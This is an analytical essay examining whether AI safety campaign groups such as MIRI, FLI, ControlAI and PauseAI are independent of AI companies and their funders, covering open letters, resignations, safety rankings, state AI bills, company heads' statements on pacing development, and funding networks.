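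Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for about four years, announced in January 2025 that he had left and that the pace of AI development frightened him. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned, warning in a letter that the world was in peril. Commentators quickly read it as a protest against compromises on safety, according to NE Herald's *‘World in peril’* (2026). But Sharma had written about several interconnected crises, of which AI was only one, so his letter is weak evidence for any particular charge against the company.

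The largest protest, if it counts as one, had the companies' approval. On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading laboratories published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that AI could make the future dramatically better but that nothing guarantees this. They said the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They argued that society might need more time, but that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once. So they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

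The statement did not call for an immediate slowdown or use the word "pause". Mowshowitz, who endorsed it, thinks these choices explain why so many people signed.

A copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 1,134 signatures by the end of the first day, 267 of them anonymous. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division and senior staff at Google DeepMind. Nearly half the names on the first day came from Anthropic. Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, divided each company's signatures that evening by its number of employees on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google, including DeepMind. LinkedIn gives only a rough headcount, but the fivefold gap between Anthropic and Google is too wide to be explained by that.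 Hardly anyone from Elon Musk's AI business signed.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A cynic can fairly say that it takes no courage to sign a text your chief executive supports, and that the companies lose nothing by asking a government to study something. The individual comments are harder to dismiss as public relations, because they are blunt and differ from one another. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear reaction. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, wanted the world to be ready for a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while their colleague Vie McCoy signed but said she did not favour stopping.

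Jacob Coxon was an Anthropic employee when he signed on the first day. Six weeks later, on 8 September, he resigned in a series of posts on X that accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He urged other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). The posts drew more than 115 million views. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that two people still working at Anthropic replied in agreement, and that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development.

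Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined, only four months of it at Anthropic, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The headline on Huamani's article wrongly puts all three years at Anthropic. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his, so he gave up money to speak and gains nothing if the company's value rises. This is good evidence, at least in his case, against the theory that warnings of doom are a form of advertising. But four months is a short time to get to know a company, and he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He feared that the pressure to race would make it do so. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which could give him a reason to attack a rival, but he attacked both companies.

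### The campaign groups' own ties

Almost everyone in these stories belongs to a funder or a company. Regulation groups also have working relationships with AI company staff. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that Encode helped organise "Pacing the Frontier" with another nonprofit, Guidelight AI Standards. A group that wants rules the industry can accept has good reason to talk to engineers. Those contacts might also make it more willing to settle for weak wording, and OpenAI's involvement in this text is a fair criticism of it.

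MIRI has the closest personal ties to the companies of any campaign group, and most of those ties date from its years as a research institute. Luke Muehlhauser, the former Anthropic director, once ran MIRI. Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI researcher, now leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment methods. The Future of Life Institute is linked to Anthropic through Jaan Tallinn. ControlAI's parent start-up, Conjecture, never competed with the largest laboratories.

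The protest groups have weaker ties to AI companies. Most of their founders came from other fields, and contact usually starts on the company side, when a frightened employee sends money or a researcher such as Coxon resigns and new volunteers sign up. If this biases the groups, it probably does so in favour of the employees they hear from. A group whose donors and informants work at Anthropic might get angry at OpenAI more easily than at Anthropic.

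People with a shared history don't always make the same demands. Hubinger signed "Pacing the Frontier", but Nate Soares, MIRI's president, called it decent by the standards of 2024 but too soft. He approved of the passage about AI research running out of control. He objected to the words "to realize AI's potential" because, he argued, that potential includes killing everyone, and he thought security measures and oversight would be useless against machines that were improving themselves. He wrote that the authorities would close a bridge at once if experts disagreed this much about whether it would fall down.

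## What the groups' conduct shows about their independence from the companies

If shares and friendships make the campaign groups go easy on any company, that company is most likely Anthropic. Two of its first investors help fund PauseAI Global, one of them also funds MIRI, and some Anthropic staff used to work alongside MIRI's leaders. If the groups do favour Anthropic, we would expect them to protest less there than at other companies, grade it more generously, back the laws it backs, and keep quiet when it lets them down.

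### Protests at company offices

In September 2025 three people went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices, according to Transformer. Guido Reichstadter fasted for 30 days at Anthropic. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted at Google DeepMind in London and stopped sooner. Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, to promise a halt if the other companies also stopped. Hassabis has since backed a pause in principle, but there is no evidence that the strikers changed his mind.

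OpenAI has faced the most disruption, because Stop AI blocked its doors, but the group has also targeted people close to Anthropic. One of its activists heckled Neil Buddy Shah, the chair of Anthropic's trust, at an effective altruism conference and then insulted the audience. In April 2025 a protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist who has long warned about AI. Stop AI has also criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky on social media. The group attacks its natural allies too freely to be protecting Anthropic, but for the same reason, heckling Shah doesn't show a special grudge against the company.

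The London march of February 2026 fits the charge better. The British outlet Real Media reported that the marchers heard speeches at each office they visited. They didn't go to Anthropic's London office. The most likely reason is that the other companies have offices close together around King's Cross. PauseAI UK's biggest campaign, over broken safety commitments, also concerned DeepMind, which is the obvious target for a British group lobbying British politicians. Still, one of the march's organisers, Pull the Plug, has an anonymous donor in the AI industry, and anyone who suspects that donor of working at Anthropic could cite the route as evidence.

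### How the Future of Life Institute grades the companies

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) takes no money from AI companies, but Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic shareholder, sits on its board. FLI publishes a ranking of AI companies, and Anthropic is first.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index*, which covers nine companies, in July 2026. FLI's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains, using published documents, benchmark scores, news reports and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies, each covering only the domains they knew about. They used absolute standards, so every company could fail, and they could weight the indicators as they liked. FLI converted the letter grades into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged them within each domain,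 and then averaged the domain scores.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D |
| Overall score | 2.66 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | 2.01 (C) | 0.65 (F) |

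Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, both Chinese, got a D-. DeepSeek, the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI failed.

Most of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI can be explained without bias. Its biggest advantage, a full grade, is in governance, where the reviewers looked at each company's legal structure and whistleblower protections. Its next biggest are in current harms, which relies on benchmark scores, and in information sharing, where it gets credit for publishing its models' standing instructions and the document describing how they should behave. Outsiders can check most of this. The lead also doesn't depend on any one domain. It averages 0.45 of a point on the letter grades, and would still be 0.34 without governance.

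The method leaves room for bias. FLI chose the indicators and the reviewers, and it keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether one generous reviewer raised a company's grade. Two indicators reward companies for cooperating with FLI, one for answering its questionnaire and the other for endorsing its Statement on Superintelligence. FLI admits it has to take companies' official reports as true and struggles to distinguish a secretive company from a careless one. The method therefore favors companies that write a lot about safety, and Anthropic writes the most.

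But one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause on its own had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Others objected to its race towards AI that improves itself and to its military work, including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. In existential safety, the subject FLI cares about most, Anthropic got the same D+ as OpenAI. Musk's company got a failing grade, although he had paid for FLI's first research grants.

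Two of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur of Encode and David Krueger of Evitable, run advocacy groups. In a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with the grades, Krueger called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

Anthropic still benefits from the Future of Life Institute's index, because a company that markets itself on safety can advertise its first place and leave out its C+. Journalists have mostly not helped it do this. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the broken promises and mentioned the ranking later. The institute's own *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025) took the same approach when it announced the previous edition in December, in which Anthropic also got a C+.

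### Positions on particular laws

California's SB 1047 would have made the developers of the most expensive models test them for catastrophic risks and keep the ability to shut them down. FLI backed the bill's sponsors, Encode and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, including dropping a proposed state agency for such models and the state's power to sue before any harm had happened. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, accepted much of what Anthropic asked for. Dario Amodei then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but he did not endorse it. The governor vetoed the bill.

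SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires less. Large developers must publish their safety rules, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Encode was again a sponsor, and Anthropic endorsed the bill about three weeks before it became law. OpenAI had urged the governor to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead.

The same summer, Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws. Amodei opposed the ban in the *New York Times*, FLI and the main regulation groups lobbied against it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. OpenAI pressed that year for federal law to override state rules. In spring 2026 it endorsed legislation in Illinois, including a bill that would largely shield it from liability, according to ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*.

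| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Barring state AI laws | Halting work towards superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI (campaign group) | for | none known | against | for |
| Encode (regulation group) | sponsor | sponsor | against | does not demand it |
| Anthropic | mildly for, once amended | for | against | against |
| OpenAI | against | preferred federal or European rules | for | against |

Anthropic's position is closer to the groups' than OpenAI's is on every state measure, and a critic could say that the groups are helping Anthropic write rules its rivals will find harder to meet. In the case of SB 1047, the order of events counts against that. The groups sponsored the bill while Anthropic was still objecting to it, and Anthropic got its changes from the senator. The groups kept supporting the weaker version, but regulation groups nearly always take the bill they can get, and these groups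 would probably have done so whichever company had asked for the changes.

The campaign groups differ from Anthropic in supporting a ban on superintelligence, which no AI company could back without giving up its main project. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the magazine *Reason*, it would outlaw superintelligence and systems that show certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal department for AI. Miotti of ControlAI welcomed it as the first American bill to ban superintelligent AI. ControlAI has also hardened its demands in Britain. Alex Amadori of ControlAI says more than 70 politicians now want the prime minister to lead an international agreement prohibiting superintelligence, which goes well beyond the binding regulation that the group's earlier supporters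 backed.

### What the company heads said about slowing down

The argument over whether AI companies want a pause began on 4 June 2026, when Anthropic published a post called "When AI builds itself". Anthropic wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve other AI systems without human help, could make it harder for people to keep control, and that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Newspapers around the world reported a call for a pause. Five days later Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that an international body should be able to coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed".

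Some people who don't share the groups' fears suspected that Anthropic's warning was marketing. Abeba Birhane, who runs an AI accountability laboratory at Trinity College Dublin, called it a "clever marketing trick", according to the Irish Examiner's *Anthropic call for AI pause a 'clever marketing trick'*. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) treated the warning as a return to the 2023 open letter, whose predictions had not come true.

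In an article published on 10 June, ControlAI argued that the companies had not asked for a pause, only said they wanted the option to stop, and that neither had committed to anything. It accused them of soothing worried employees and politicians with talk of risk while promising investors that they would be first to automate AI research. It compared them to the tobacco industry, whose better lobbyists looked concerned while carrying on as before. It also quoted Anthropic's Jack Clark, who told CNN when asked about a pause, "We're going to keep building it."

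ControlAI was right about the wording, and its central advice, to judge companies by what they do, is sound, but it was less fair to Clark. It wrote that he had sidestepped the danger of losing control when CNN asked about the downside of self-improving AI. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* quoted his full answer, which ended with Clark asking how people could keep control of fleets of AI scientists much larger and faster than any before. ControlAI's error made Anthropic look worse than it was, and a front for the company would be unlikely to make that mistake.

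Hours after ControlAI's article, Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay calling for mandatory tests. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research among the risks he wanted the tests to cover. Amadori rejected the plan the same day, objecting that it restricted the release of dangerous systems but not their development, and that it relied on a coalition of democracies reaching superintelligence first. He thought a race between blocs would make everyone cut corners on safety and give the losing side reason to attack before the winner finished. Even if the plan worked, he argued, it would leave one group in charge of the world, and he didn't trust Amodei with that. He also quoted MIRI's Nate Soares, who complained that Amodei was "softpedaling" and had buried loss of control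 in a single line.

By September the company heads had shifted their positions. On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed giving outside evaluators permanent access to AI companies' systems, on the same terms as employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on shared safety standards, with an exemption from competition law if they needed one, and governments to cooperate internationally. He argued that an extra year or two before models became critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

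Altman agreed and promised OpenAI's evaluators the same access. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." He suggested that companies review one another's models but did not commit xAI to outside evaluators, according to LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026). Hassabis thought the direction was right but the details were unfinished. In July he had proposed an industry standards body that would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reported that the whole exchange took nine hours.

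None of the four called for a halt. Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", as quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. ControlAI's complaint from June therefore still applied, but with less force, because Anthropic had now made a promise that outsiders could check and OpenAI had stopped some training. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that OpenAI suspended training of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little over two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold.

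The digital rights group Fight for the Future, which campaigns against surveillance and has no known ties to effective altruism, answered on the Monday. Its director, Evan Greer, said in a press release, *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), that nobody could trust "these self-interested billionaires" to regulate themselves, but that people should believe them about the danger. Greer wanted strict rules that neither undermined open-source models nor entrenched the largest companies. The press release also described the company heads as calling for a "pause", the mistake that ControlAI had spent June correcting.

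ControlAI and Fight for the Future distrust the companies about equally, though only ControlAI came out of the AI safety world. Krueger was less critical than either group in July, calling the companies' first gestures towards a slowdown "welcome" but insufficient. David Sacks, a technology investor and critic of AI regulation, also questioned Amodei's motives, so distrust of Anthropic doesn't indicate what a person wants done about AI.

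### Working at AI companies

The campaigners' most bitter quarrel is with people who share their fears about AI. When Anthropic started in 2021, prominent figures in AI safety encouraged engineers to join it. Anthropic went on to sell its models through Amazon and to the American military, and more effective altruists began to doubt that advice.

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, among the harshest critics of these careers, argues that safety-minded staff lend the company their good name and get little say in return, and that their friends outside become reluctant to demand that it stop. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, worked in the AI industry for twelve years before he quit. He told the London march that leaving was the only thing a decent human being could do, and he wants the public to see jobs in AI as antisocial. PauseAI UK accepts donations from people who hold such jobs, which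 is barely compatible with his position.

People inside the companies don't usually reply that the danger is small. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying to behave responsibly, but admitted that it had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligent system on humanity's side. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, speaking for himself, that safety work takes time and that developers must hold back their systems' capabilities to allow for it. Amodei's defence, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026), is that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or hand it to authoritarian governments.

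Each side has some evidence. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause while employing more safety researchers than almost anyone, as Elmore would expect. But OpenAI could suspend a training run only because people inside the company noticed a problem and somebody listened. Critics have asked Anthropic's staff to write down in advance what would make them leave. The request is reasonable, because without such a list an employee can always decide that the latest disappointment wasn't bad enough to leave over. Coxon left, and Jon Benton left Anthropic at about the same time, complaining that AI companies were underinvesting in safety.

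Members of this community also criticize one another. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has accused ControlAI's leaders of deception, particularly of mixing up extinction risk with other issues to win political fights. Miotti replied with a list of newspaper articles and parliamentary testimony about extinction going back to 2023. Amadori said the specific complaints concerned only a campaign against deepfakes and a private request that moderators deal with two rude comments. Miotti's list shows that ControlAI doesn't hide its fear of extinction, but it doesn't settle whether the deepfake campaign was a fair way to gather support.

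### Does harshness follow the money?

MIRI is the clearest case against the charge that the groups aren't independent of the companies. Tallinn funded its 2025 grant, and a year later its president publicly ridiculed Anthropic's chief executive for playing down the danger. FLI ranked Anthropic first but also blamed it for weakening safety rules across the industry. ControlAI, whose parent start-up Tallinn backed, has been the most persistent critic.

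A group's goals predict how it treats Anthropic better than its funding does. Groups that demand a halt to AI development attack every company that won't stop. Encode wants laws that can pass, so it works with company staff and accepts amendments. It would have to do this whoever funded it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports both kinds of group.

This sample is small and poor. It consists of groups that journalists write about, and journalists like harsh quotations. Suppose there were eight groups, four with money from AI shareholders and four without, and a fair judge found four of the eight soft on Anthropic. Even if money made no difference, at least three of the four soft groups would have shareholder money about 24% of the time. With so few groups, neither a fairly strong pattern nor the lack of one proves much.

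Influence also wouldn't have to show up as softer public criticism. A funder who dislikes a group's attacks can decline to renew a grant, and nobody outside will know why. The groups could also have kept some criticisms to themselves. PauseAI Global is the best place to look for such an effect, because it had little money from Anthropic's investors before 2026 and now depends on it heavily. If its protests shift away from Anthropic over the next two years while Anthropic's conduct stays the same, the critics will have their first real evidence of influence.

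## What network maps, subpoenas and official letters show about the charge of being a front

A front is an organisation that hides who it works for. Critics have variously called the campaign groups fronts for a handful of billionaires, for AI companies that want rules to shut out smaller rivals, and for China or some other foreign power. They cite the same grants and friendships to support more than one of these charges, but each charge would need different evidence. A billionaire's front should change course when the billionaire wants it to. A company's front should ask for rules that its sponsor can bear and its rivals can't. A foreign government's front should have money or instructions from abroad.

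The charges also conflict with each other. Within five days in October 2025, OpenAI said it suspected the pro-regulation group Encode of working with a competitor, perhaps Elon Musk, and David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed Anthropic for the spread of state AI laws. Encode had just helped to pass one of those laws.

### Funded advisers in Washington

The best evidence for the billionaire charge came early, in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had effectively created the nonprofit in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first group of fellows. Horizon paid their salaries while they worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators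 leading on AI legislation for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

Open Philanthropy also paid for some of the outside expertise that Congress relied on. It gave the research institute RAND $15.5 million in spring 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. It had given $97 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that gets almost all its money from Open Philanthropy.

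Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention away from bias, misinformation and privacy, and towards licensing rules that would entrench the leading companies. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of another philanthropic network, told them about 40 congressional staff had seen it, and asked them to keep it and his name off the internet. RAND explained that the draft wasn't final.

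Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, and called the idea of a financial motive "misguided". Dustin Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. But Open Philanthropy had said in an August 2022 document that it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity. Levine would not say how much the fellowships had cost since the first $3 million.

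This is good evidence that a billionaire's foundation paid for people near the centre of AI lawmaking, and that the public could not easily see it. It isn't evidence about the campaign groups, because Horizon, RAND and CSET don't ask for a halt and PauseAI was five months old when the article appeared. The two companies the network supposedly served also disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt it, while Anthropic's Jack Clark had opposed it that June because it "looks like picking winners".

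### Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, tried to chart the whole field. In her review of 2023 for Techdirt, she added up grants listed on effective altruist organisations' websites and in public databases such as OpenBook, and found that effective altruism had put half a billion dollars into what she called the AI existential risk ecosystem since 2014. By November 2025 her total had passed $1 billion. She traced the money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, and named Open Philanthropy as by far the largest.

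That month Sacks cited her research in a post on X, arguing that Americans distrust AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" has spent $1 billion on propaganda (Roytburg 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). As evidence, he noted that 83% of people in China see more benefit than harm in AI, compared with 39% in the United States. The gap between two such different countries has many possible causes, so it doesn't show what effect the money had.

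Weiss-Blatt had counted money meant to study or reduce extinction risk, but Sacks treated it all as money for persuading the public. Her map has hundreds of entries, including university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs. They share a subject but not necessarily a view on what to do about it. The field's own directory, *Map of AI Safety v2*, sorts its listings into 16 categories. Advocacy is one, and the others include empirical research, forecasting, career support, podcasts and even "capabilities research".

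The word "propaganda" fits some of the largest grants badly. Any full count of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI risk would include CSET's $97 million and the $30 million it gave in 2017 to OpenAI, which builds the technology. Together, these would make up more than an eighth of Sacks's $1 billion. If campaigns for a halt had received the same share as in 2025, roughly 1% to 5%, they would have had $10 million to $50 million of the total.

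The true figure could be much higher if Weiss-Blatt counted all of the roughly $500 million that FLI made from Buterin's 2021 gift. In that case, up to half of a $1 billion total went to one campaign group, though FLI has since passed most of the money on. But if Open Philanthropy is by far the largest donor, she can hardly have counted all of it unless the total is well above $1 billion.

Mentioning Bankman-Fried makes the charge more vivid but adds little evidence for it. His exchange collapsed in November 2022, before PauseAI, ControlAI or Stop AI existed, so he can't have funded any of them.

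The totals have kept growing. The New York Post, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, reported that the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, had found $5.9 billion of spending by a network around Coefficient Giving, and $37.8 billion more in pledges. Only $611 million of the $5.9 billion, about a tenth, had gone to political candidates, groups that hide their donors, and AI safety organisations such as FLI. Coefficient Giving has long paid for malaria nets and farm animal welfare, so its donors' total spending doesn't show how much they spend on AI. Nick Heer, who writes Pixel Envy, called the Post's presentation deceptive.

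Weiss-Blatt separately argues that effective altruism is itself a kind of front. Her Techdirt article *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* collects forum posts in which members discussed using cheap, proven health charities to recruit people and introducing them to AI later. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in 2015 that even supporters of AI risk charities agreed "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that year that extinction risk could not be the movement's public face.

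These posts are evidence that leading members managed what newcomers saw, but they are weaker evidence of a plan to deceive, because people debated the practice on public forums and several of those she quotes disliked it. The campaign groups do the opposite. Ten years after that post, Yudkowsky co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and ControlAI mainly criticizes the rest of the field for not speaking plainly about extinction.

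### Grants and control

A map of grants can reveal funding ties that nobody involved has mentioned. In 2023, a witness from RAND and another from CSET testified together in the Senate about long-term AI risks, and readers of Politico's article could see that the two institutions shared a funder. Senators could reasonably have wanted to know that before treating the witnesses as independent voices.

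But a payment doesn't show how much pressure the donor could have put on a recipient that disobeyed, which depends on how much of the recipient's budget the donor supplies and whether anyone else would have replaced the money. CSET would struggle to survive without Open Philanthropy, while RAND gets most of its money from government contracts and would be little affected. A network map draws the same line from Open Philanthropy to each.

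A single funder can also create thousands of links on a network map. By one outside count, Coefficient Giving made 226 AI safety grants in 2025. If each had gone to a different organisation, 25,425 pairs of organisations would have had a funder in common. A map linking every pair would look equally dense whether the organisations worked together, opposed one another or had never met.

Some groups and donors linked by funding disagree strongly. Open Philanthropy funded both OpenAI and MIRI, which now wants to stop OpenAI's main work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports both MIRI and Encode. Buterin's gift to FLI would be among the largest on any map of the campaign groups' funding, yet he has publicly attacked how FLI uses it.

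Better evidence of control would be a message telling a group what to demand, a grant that ended after a disagreement, or several groups adopting a donor's new position within weeks of each other. Critics haven't produced any of these for the campaign groups. The groups and donors hold most of such evidence, so its absence doesn't clear them. But without it, the charge still rests on the connections drawn on network maps.

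### Funded journalism

The same donors also fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which trains reporters, places them in newsrooms and pays them while they are there. Open Philanthropy was its largest donor, and FLI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund each gave between $100,000 and $1 million, according to Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists about ten other supporters, many of them individuals or family funds, and names the newsletter Transformer as a Tarbell project. Tarbell's fellowship grew from 7 reporters in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

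After a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported on OpenAI's subpoenas to its nonprofit critics, OpenAI complained privately to NBC that FLI, one of the groups in the story, had helped fund the reporter's fellowship. NBC then added a disclosure (Tani, 2025, *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*). OpenAI was right about the conflict, and readers should have known of it from the start, but nobody has shown that the story was wrong.

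Tarbell says it never directs coverage, assignments or angles. People at Bloomberg, NBC and the Verge's parent company told Tani that their own editors supervised the fellows. The *Washington Examiner* read the 2025 fellows' articles and found that safety and regulation were among the most common topics, and that many of the angles, such as chatbots and self-harm or AI-generated misinformation, were popular with AI safety advocates. The newspaper didn't compare them with articles by other AI reporters, who also often write about chatbots and self-harm, so its review can't show how the funding affected the coverage. It also described FLI as funded by Open Philanthropy, although Open Philanthropy's last recorded grant to FLI dates from 2020.

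The funding could influence coverage without anyone giving instructions. A programme that selects people who are interested in AI's dangers, and teaches them for ten weeks before they start work, will probably produce more stories about danger. It also gives newsrooms a reason to have an AI reporter when they are cutting other staff. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* lists stipends of $60,000 to $80,000, with more for senior fellows. Sixteen people at those rates would cost about $1 million to $1.3 million a year, a small sum for the donors that would give the newsrooms a good deal of reporting.

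AI companies pay newsrooms too. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024) reported that the two firms would give $5 million in grants and $5 million in credits for their products. Each of the first five newspapers received $500,000 to hire an AI specialist for two years, and Lenfest Institute (2025) announced five more partners, including ProPublica and the owner of the *Boston Globe*. These specialists work on the business and don't write news, so the comparison with Tarbell is imperfect. Still, an editor whose newspaper relies on OpenAI to pay a staff member also has a conflict to disclose when writing about OpenAI.

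### Bootleggers and Baptists

A more careful version of the charge that the groups serve AI companies does not require secret payments. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays won the support of both Baptists and bootleggers. Baptists backed the laws on moral grounds and gave them a respectable public argument, while bootleggers backed them because they profited when legal shops closed for the day.

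The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the idea of Baptists and bootleggers to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists were people who sincerely believed that AI could destroy humanity. His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if the government licensed a few AI suppliers and shielded them from start-ups and open-source software. He added that people who draw salaries or grants for attacking AI are probably bootleggers too. Andreessen had his own interest, since his firm invests in AI start-ups.

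The argument is strong because it doesn't depend on the campaigners being dishonest, only on who gains from the rules they want. If complying with a licensing law cost $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 million would lose 10% of it, while one with $50 billion would lose 0.01%. Levine, of Open Philanthropy, told Politico that the effect would be the opposite, because rules on the most powerful models would burden only the firms rich enough to build them. Both can be right, because a flat rule hurts small firms more, while a rule with a high threshold exempts them until they grow.

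By this test the argument fits the licensing proposals of 2023 better than it fits later laws. California's SB 53 applies to large developers, so it does little harm to start-ups. The argument fits a halt worst. Bootleggers liked Sunday closing because they could go on selling, but a ban on training more powerful models would stop the leading companies from making their next product. A halt might still suit whichever firm was ahead when it began, but no leading company has asked for one.

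Sacks made the charge against Anthropic directly on 14 October 2025, when he wrote that it was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a state regulatory "frenzy" that harmed start-ups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was responding to Jack Clark's essay about his fears of AI, which Clark had first given as a speech at a conference in Berkeley. Vice President JD Vance had suggested in February that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

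Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Dario Amodei rejected the accusation a week later and stressed that he and Vance agreed AI should benefit people. The investor Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic. Zeff (2025) remarked in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that a truly sophisticated strategy would probably not make an enemy of the federal government. Zeff had heard Clark's speech and thought it sincere, but one listener's impression is weak evidence, and an accusation of regulatory capture doesn't depend on sincerity anyway.

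The lobbying record is a better test of the charge. In *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely points to the industry's opposition to SB 1047, the stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. If OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted safety laws as a barrier to entry, they should have welcomed the bill, but they opposed it. Some venture capital firms also fought it and spread a rumour that it would send start-up founders to jail. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, counted this among many misrepresentations of the bill.

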